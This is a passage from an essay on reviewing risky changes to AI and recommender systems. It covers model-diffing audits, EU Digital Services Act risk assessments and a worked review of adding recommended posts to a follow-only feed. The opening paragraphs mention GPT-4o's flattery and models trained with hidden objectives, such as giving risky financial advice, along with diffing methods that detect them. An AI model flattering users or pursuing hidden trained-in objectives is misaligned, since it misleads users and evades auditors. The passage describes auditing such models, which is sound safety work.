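Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the method found undocumented changes. For example, the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The method also detected a model that other researchers had trained to give risky financial advice, even though harmful advice distinguished it from the comparison model on only 3.4% of prompts. But it missed a model trained to assume that its user was a woman, because that assumption never appeared in answers to the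 prompts used. Kempf and colleagues conclude that these methods are not ready to serve as safety audits on their own.

A comparison like this might well have flagged GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, since users could see it in ordinary answers. For changes that don't appear in ordinary answers, developers can compare more than the models' text. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models give to every possible next word, and found hidden training objectives in harder settings where an earlier method had failed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the models' internal features and describes this as a first step towards finding "unknown unknowns", which other tests must then confirm. All these methods produce a list of differences, and someone still has to decide which differences matter.

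### Europe's duty to assess a change first

Since 2023 the largest platforms have had a legal duty that resembles management of change. The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess the risks they pose to minors, elections, public health and several other interests. They must do this every year and before deploying any function "likely to have a critical impact on the risks identified". The law specifically requires them to consider their recommender systems.

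The clearest test so far involved TikTok, which launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain in April 2024 with a programme that rewarded users for tasks such as watching videos. Within weeks of the launch, the European Commission opened a case because it suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risks beforehand, particularly the risk of addiction in children. TikTok suspended the programme, and that August it made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU.

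In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok chatbot functions to its service. It also extended an older case to cover X's recommender systems, including the switch to one based on Grok. Opening a case does not mean the Commission has found that X broke the law.

A coalition of civil society groups analysed the first round of annual reports in 2025 and found that they concentrated on users' content and gave too little attention to risks from the platforms' own design. These groups campaign for stricter enforcement, but the reports are public, so anyone can check the complaint.

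The duty might not catch the loss of an unstated constraint, because a company that has never recognised a protection is unlikely to judge that removing it has a critical impact. Facebook also opened its feed gradually, and each increase in recommended posts might have seemed too small to need an assessment. The law still gives reviewers a broad list of risks, which they lacked in 2020, and the list applies whether or not a company has noticed a particular safeguard.

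### A review of dropping the social-graph filter

If a service whose feed shows only posts from followed accounts wants to add recommended posts, a review could begin by asking what the change makes possible. Any public post can now reach any user, and a post can reach millions of people without anyone resharing it. The ranker can also build a feed around one user's weakness. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) notes that recommenders may associate posts promoting eating disorders with posts about recovering from them. Under the filter, someone who followed only recovery accounts would see the harmful posts only if one of those accounts reshared them, but without the filter, the ranker could show them to her because she is interested in recovery.

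The reviewers then ask what had prevented this. An STPA diagram helps because it includes people as controllers. With the filter in place, users control which posts the ranker may consider by following and unfollowing accounts, and they limit a post's spread by declining to reshare it. After the change, neither action limits the recommended posts. A "not interested" button is a weaker replacement because the ranker treats it as one signal that others can outweigh. The reviewers can see this before anyone has measured any harm, which gives them a reason to ask for a stronger control, such as a setting that permanently turns off recommendations.

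Reviewers next consider who could exploit the change. A scammer no longer needs followers. He can post a thousand versions of a message, keep the few that the ranker spreads, and repeat. Political campaigns can do the same. The company's owner can now put a favoured account in front of people who never followed it. Ordinary authors may also drift towards whatever the ranker rewards, without meaning any harm.

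The company would then run a trial comparing two ranked feeds, one with recommended posts and one without. Both would be ranked so that the ranker's effect isn't mistaken for the effect of the recommended posts. The table lists possible measures, with invented thresholds.

| Protection that might be lost | What to measure | When to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Users choose their sources | Blocks, mutes and abuse reports per million posts viewed | The trial cannot rule out a 10% rise |
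| Wide reach needs many people to pass a post on | Share of the 1,000 most-viewed posts that fact-checkers rate false | The share rises by 2 percentage points |
| The ranker has few posts to choose from | Reviewers' ratings of the top ten posts in random users' feeds, without knowing the source | Harmful posts rise by 1 in 1,000 |
| Authors write for people who know them | Hostility in posts by authors whom the company randomly makes eligible for recommendation | Hostility rises by 5% |

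The reviewers should set the thresholds before seeing any results, and someone outside the product team should have the authority to stop the release. Otherwise, if the change greatly increases the time users spend on the product, almost any threshold will seem negotiable.

The company should also prepare to reverse the change. X's users could return to a chronological feed but not to their old follow lists, so the company should save each user's list at the start and label every later follow that came from a recommended post. If it brings back the filter, it can show users the accounts they followed this way and let them decide which to keep.

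If Facebook had held such a review in 2020, it would probably still have opened the feed to recommended posts, because friends were posting less, competitors were growing and many users enjoy such posts. But the review might have led Facebook to begin with a small supply of checked posts, correct the ranker's objective before widening the choice of posts, and keep a large holdout group, whose results would now settle much of the argument about the filter.

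### Hindsight, cost and slow effects

This review is easy to design now, after years of argument about recommended posts, but engineers in 2016 would have seen the filter as one of hundreds of design choices, and most of the others protected nobody. A fair test of any review method would therefore hide from reviewers how each change turned out. Organisers could give them a mix of old proposals, some harmful and some not, and count both the dangers they find and the false alarms they raise.

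False alarms wear reviewers down. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a year and 20 of them remove a real protection. Good reviewers catch 18 of those but also flag a fifth of the harmless changes, which adds 196 false alarms. Only about one alarm in twelve is real, and staff who see that many false alarms may start to treat the review as a formality, as the reviewers at Geismar did.

Keeping every old limit would also keep many bad ones. One possible compromise is to follow the chemical industry, which exempts replacements in kind from special review. Retraining the same ranker on newer data would normally be exempt. A new source of posts, a new objective or a large increase in the system's search power would need review, because these changes can turn a harmless flaw in the objective into a harmful one. Reviewers would still miss the gradual erosion of a protection through many routine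 updates.

Engineers can keep checking for slow effects after release. In slides on aviation safety, the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) explains that accidents occur when safety assumptions are wrong from the start or become wrong as conditions change. Leveson, in *Managing Operational Risk through an Assumption-Based Leading Safety Indicators Program*, proposes turning those assumptions into early warning signs. Engineers write down what must stay true for a decision to remain safe, choose a measurement that would show when it is no longer true, and plan what to do if that happens.

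A review in 2022 might have approved Facebook's recommended posts partly because they made up only about 15% of the feed. If the company had written down that assumption and promised a new review when the share reached 30%, it would have had to do that review by early 2026, when unconnected posts reached 39% of views in the United States.
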